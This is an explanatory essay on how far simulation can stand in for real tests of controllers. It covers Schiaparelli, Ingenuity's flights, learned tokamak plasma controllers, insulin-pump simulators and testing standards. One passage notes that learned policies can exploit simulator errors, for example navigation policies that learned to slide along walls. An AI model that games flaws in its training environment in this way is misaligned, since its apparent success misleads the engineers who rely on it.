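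Schiaparelli had little backup equipment because a shortage of money had led the project to drop its duplicate electronics. Even so, the inquiry believed that the lander could perhaps have recovered with the equipment on board, for instance by using the radar to work out which way was down. It recommended simple checks that work even if the parachute model is wrong, such as rejecting a negative altitude or a fall from 3.7 kilometres to below ground within one second.

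Another error turned the swinging into a crash. The engineers believed that the warning flag stayed on for 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured this, and it stayed on much longer. At an assumed rate of 200 degrees per second, the error would grow to only 3 degrees in 15 milliseconds and would take about 0.8 seconds to reach 165 degrees. If the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds, the inquiry says, Schiaparelli would probably have landed safely, and nobody would have discovered the other faults. The landing would have seemed to confirm a parachute model that was wrong.

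### Ingenuity's partial tests

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter weighed 1.8 kilograms and had to fly in air 1–2% as dense as Earth's. It would tumble without constant control, and radio signals from Earth took too long for remote piloting. No place on Earth combines Martian air, gravity and terrain, so engineers ran a set of tests that each reproduced part of the problem. Grip, Lam and colleagues describe these tests in *Flight Control System for NASA's Mars Helicopter*.

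| Test | What it reproduced | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Rotor experiments in a vacuum chamber, with about 900 small fans | thin air and wind of up to 11 m/s | free flight |
| Flights in the chamber, with a tether carrying part of the weight | thin air, Martian weight and the complete control system | real terrain and sideways travel beyond 0.5 m |
| Outdoor flights of the navigation system on a commercial drone | real ground and long distances | thin air and Ingenuity's own rotors |
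| Drop tests of the landing gear | touchdown at Martian weight | flight |
| Computer simulation | all these conditions together | anything missing from the models |

The tether also steadied the helicopter slightly, which made the chamber flights a little too easy, but the team understood this effect well enough to model it.

In one set of simulations, Grip and colleagues ran 247 complete flights. They varied the wind, the air density, the shape and texture of the ground, the motors, the sensor errors and the computer's delays, and generally chose ranges meant to include the extremes. Every simulated touchdown was well within the limits, which included a sideways speed of at most 0.5 metres per second. By the $3/n$ rule, this gives an upper bound of about 1.2% on the failure rate, but only for simulators drawn in the same way. The team also knew that the wind data lacked rapid gusts, so the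 simulated helicopter tilted less than a real one would.

The chamber tests improved the simulator before the flight, and *HeliCAT-DARTS* (Leake, Grip and colleagues, 2024) describes one correction. Ingenuity had two rotors, one above the other. In a hover, the lower rotor received all the air that the upper one pushed down, but in forward flight the wind carried some of this air away. A simulator tuned for hovering therefore predicted the wrong thrust at 11.2 metres per second. The team found the error by measuring the thrust in the chamber and then adjusted the model. Schiaparelli's engineers had no comparable measurement of their parachute at its opening speed.

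NASA also limited the first flights to mild weather and flat ground that the team had inspected in photographs, and Ingenuity flew only after the rover that had carried it had driven to a safe distance. A helicopter cannot safely shut down in the air, so the fallback for any serious fault was to land immediately. If the main flight computer received no navigation data for a tenth of a second, it switched to a simpler estimate of the helicopter's motion and began an emergency landing.

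### What 72 flights revealed

NASA had planned up to five flights for Ingenuity. It made 72 in almost three years, according to NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024). This is the most successful of these cases, and the later flights also tested the simulator.

On Ingenuity's sixth flight, the navigation system lost one camera image, and every later image arrived with the wrong time attached. The helicopter swung by more than 20 degrees but landed safely about five metres from its target. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* gives two main reasons for the safe landing. The engineers had not foreseen this fault, but they had designed the controller to stay stable despite large errors, including timing errors. They had also programmed the helicopter to ignore the camera just before landing, which stopped the false corrections.

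As the flights became more ambitious, the team relied more on simulation. For Flight 56, it rejected a direct 500-metre route because a steep slope near the end could have triggered an early landing. It ran 40 to 80 varied simulations of each alternative. Leake and colleagues report that the real result generally fell within the range of simulated results, and that only a few flights ended outside the expected landing area or the chosen airfield. They attribute these misses mainly to wind and to ground that was rougher than the simulated map.

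Ingenuity's final flights were over steep sand ripples with few visible features. The helicopter measured its sideways speed by tracking details on the ground with a camera, and its designers had assumed flat, pebbly terrain. SpaceNews reported that the navigation system began to have trouble on Flight 70. On Flight 71 it triggered an emergency landing, and the helicopter landed moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times the design limit.

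On Flight 72, in January 2024, Ingenuity rose to 12 metres for a short check. About 20 seconds after take-off, the camera could no longer detect enough features to track. The helicopter landed hard and all four rotor blades broke. The investigators consider the navigation failure the most likely cause, but they could not rule out that wear or hidden damage from the previous flight contributed.

The varied simulations and partial tests had been adequate for the helicopter's original mission, but it then flew over terrain unlike the ground its designers had planned for. Tests can therefore stop covering the conditions a robot meets even when the machine and its software haven't changed, so a team that validates a policy for one place has to check it again before using it in another.

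Ingenuity's emergency landing relied on the camera, as normal flight did. The helicopter needed a low sideways speed to land safely, and it could not measure that speed accurately without the camera. An emergency landing may therefore work well after a computer fault but fail when navigation is the problem.

Schiaparelli and the early Ingenuity flights were themselves the first real trials, and simulation did not replace them. They were meant to gather experience for later missions. Both agencies could accept losing the machine, and nobody was close enough to be hurt. The same evidence would have been much less acceptable for a landing with people on board.

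### A learned controller on a fusion machine

A *tokamak* is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that controlled the plasma in TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. The network set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times per second. The team trained it entirely in simulation and did not adjust it on the machine.

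At the start of each training episode, the program drew random values for the plasma's electrical resistance, pressure and current distribution. The team based the ranges on earlier TCV experiments and also used TCV data to set the delays and noise in the simulated sensors and power supplies.

Degrave and colleagues trained the policy to avoid conditions that they knew their simulator represented badly. For example, TCV's power supplies sometimes stuck at zero when the current in a coil changed direction. In one experiment, a penalty for currents near zero made the policy apply more voltage and cross this region quickly. Such a penalty protects only against simulator flaws that the team has already discovered.

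A conventional controller started every experiment, because it could already create a plasma and hold it in place. It handed control to the network at a preset time. In the main demonstration, which lasted about a second, the plasma's current was off by an average of 0.5% and its boundary by an average of 0.75 centimetres. The network also controlled unusual plasma shapes, and in one experiment it kept two separate plasmas in the machine for a fifth of a second.

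The simulator did not calculate how external heating changes the plasma's internal pressure and current. The team ran the controller without heating before running it with heating. The plasma stayed close to its targets both times, so the policy coped with an effect that the simulator represented only by varying its parameters.

This was zero-shot transfer, but to a machine its operators knew well. The randomization ranges, delays and starting states came from recordings of TCV under other controllers. The result is therefore better evidence for using recordings from an established controller than for relying on simulation alone. Operators of a research tokamak can also expect to lose a plasma from time to time, so a failed experiment would probably have done little harm.

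Degrave and colleagues suggest that their results justify using such simulations to test control of future machines. The results do show that this kind of physical model can be accurate enough. But a new tokamak has no earlier experiments from which to set the randomization ranges, and its power supplies may have faults nobody has seen yet.

Other groups have since adopted the approach. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes controllers trained in simulation for DIII-D, an American tokamak. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites a later demonstration on DIII-D and similar work for several Chinese machines. All of these tokamaks have been built, so researchers can compare their simulators with real plasmas.

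### A controller for a reactor without data

In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) trained a policy for a simulated plasma the size of the one planned for ITER, a large tokamak under construction in France. The policy adjusts the plasma's current, heating and height to keep its stored heat energy and *safety factor* at chosen targets. The safety factor describes how the magnetic field lines twist and helps indicate whether the plasma is stable.

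During training, the plasma's properties and the actuators' errors in following commands drifted at random. In 85 of 100 tests in the same simulator, the trained policy brought both controlled quantities to within 5% of their targets.

The team then ran the policy, without retraining, in two other simulators. Each differed from the original in its model of how heat escapes from the plasma and in its settings for the density, the plasma's edge and the share of heating power that the plasma absorbs. The combined error was 5.3% in one and 4.3% in the other, compared with 3.2% in the original simulator, although the targets differed. This is a better test than new draws from the training distribution, because it changes part of the simulator's structure.

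However, all three simulators shared a good deal of software and several simplifications. None included the response times of the physical actuators or the lower-level controllers that would carry out the policy's commands. If these matter on the real machine, agreement among the simulators would not reveal it.

Another test shows why "robust" needs a careful definition. The target stored energy was 270 megajoules. Halfway through a run, the team added a constant error to the measurement the policy received. The last column shows the final measurement minus that error.

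| Error added to the measurement | Final measured energy | Final true energy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 272 MJ | 272 MJ |
| −50 MJ | 268 MJ | 318 MJ |
| −25 MJ | 271 MJ | 296 MJ |
| +25 MJ | 273 MJ | 248 MJ |
| +50 MJ | 273 MJ | 223 MJ |

Choi and colleagues correctly conclude that the policy responds to what it measures and has not merely memorized a set of commands. But the policy also drove the true energy as much as 18% away from the target because it could not recognize a faulty sensor. Schiaparelli's software similarly relied on an incorrect estimate of the lander's orientation. If too much stored energy could damage the reactor, engineers would need a second measurement or a limit that does not depend on this sensor.

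The team still recommends real tests, with the simulated policy as a starting point. It advises first running a new machine at operating points where every actuator has room to adjust, comparing the measurements with the simulation, and then moving towards the limits.

### What carries over from checking to training

Monte Carlo checks and domain randomization both depend on the range of simulators used. If the simulator has no parameter for a pulsing parachute, a hand-designed controller can pass the check without being tested on one, and a learned policy can finish training without experiencing one. The main lessons from Mars therefore apply to learned policies too: to measure the most uncertain physics separately, to have another team build or review the model, and to study the worst cases as well as random ones.

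A clean record in simulation is probably weaker evidence for a learned policy than for a hand-tuned controller. The policy can learn during training to exploit the simulator's errors, as some navigation policies did when they learned to slide along walls. Engineers tuning by hand can also fit a controller too closely to their simulator, but they make far fewer attempts and usually understand why a change helps.

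Engineers can also calculate a stability margin for a hand-designed controller. Grip and colleagues worked out how much extra delay or unexpectedly strong response Ingenuity's controller could tolerate before it became unstable. They repeated the calculation for different flight conditions, varying the measured parameters by up to 20–30%. Such a margin covers many faults at once, including some that nobody has listed. Degrave and colleagues leave a comparable analysis of their neural network to future work. Without one, engineers can add delays and errors in simulation until the policy fails, which is a rough substitute but not a proof.

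### Virtual patients before human trials

In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted tests on simulated patients as a substitute for animal trials of the algorithms that control automatic insulin pumps. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin because their bodies produce almost none, but a pump can harm them by giving too much. Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padua built the simulator, which has 300 virtual patients, including children, adolescents and adults, who differ in how their bodies respond to food and insulin.

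Substituting a simulator for animal tests was reasonable partly because animals are imperfect stand-ins for patients too. A simulator based on human data can represent differences between patients that a small group of animals cannot. It also lets researchers test dangerous errors, such as a faulty glucose sensor, without hurting anyone.

Human trials remained necessary. A team that passed the simulated stage could ask to begin a supervised study, in which doctors could measure blood sugar independently and step in. The regulator had accepted simulation only as a reason to begin such studies, so the precedent offers much less support for a robot that has no supervised stage between simulation and full use.

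### What written standards require

Three documents show how standards treat this kind of evidence. Of these, only the UN regulation on automated driving directly addresses whether simulation can replace physical tests, and it does not allow simulation to replace the tests it prescribes.

NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, requires engineers to tell decision-makers how credible a simulated result is. The original 2008 version rates eight factors from 0 to 4, including the quality of the input data, the treatment of uncertainty and the comparison with reality. The highest rating for that comparison requires agreement with data from the real system in use, so a simulator of a machine that nobody has operated cannot reach it. The standard sets no general pass mark. A project can proceed with a low rating, but the people who accept the risk should know about it.

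UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant driver supervision. Manufacturers may use simulation for situations that are difficult to create on a track or a public road. They must show that the simulator is valid for those situations, partly by comparing its results with physical tests. Approval also involves track tests, a drive on real roads and an audit of the manufacturer's safety work. The UN's wider guidelines for testing automated vehicles combine the same elements with monitoring after the vehicles enter service.

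ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft first published in 2017, covers safeguards of the Simplex kind. Developers who follow it have to support the monitor and the fallback, but not the complex controller, with the evidence that aviation normally requires for safety-critical parts. They still have to show that the fallback works on the real aircraft.

NASA and ASTM have revised their standards, and rules for automated driving are changing quickly, so a project has to check which version is in force. The details affect how much simulation a team may use, but the team still needs a simulator that someone has compared with reality. Such a simulator is hardest to provide for a machine on its first use.
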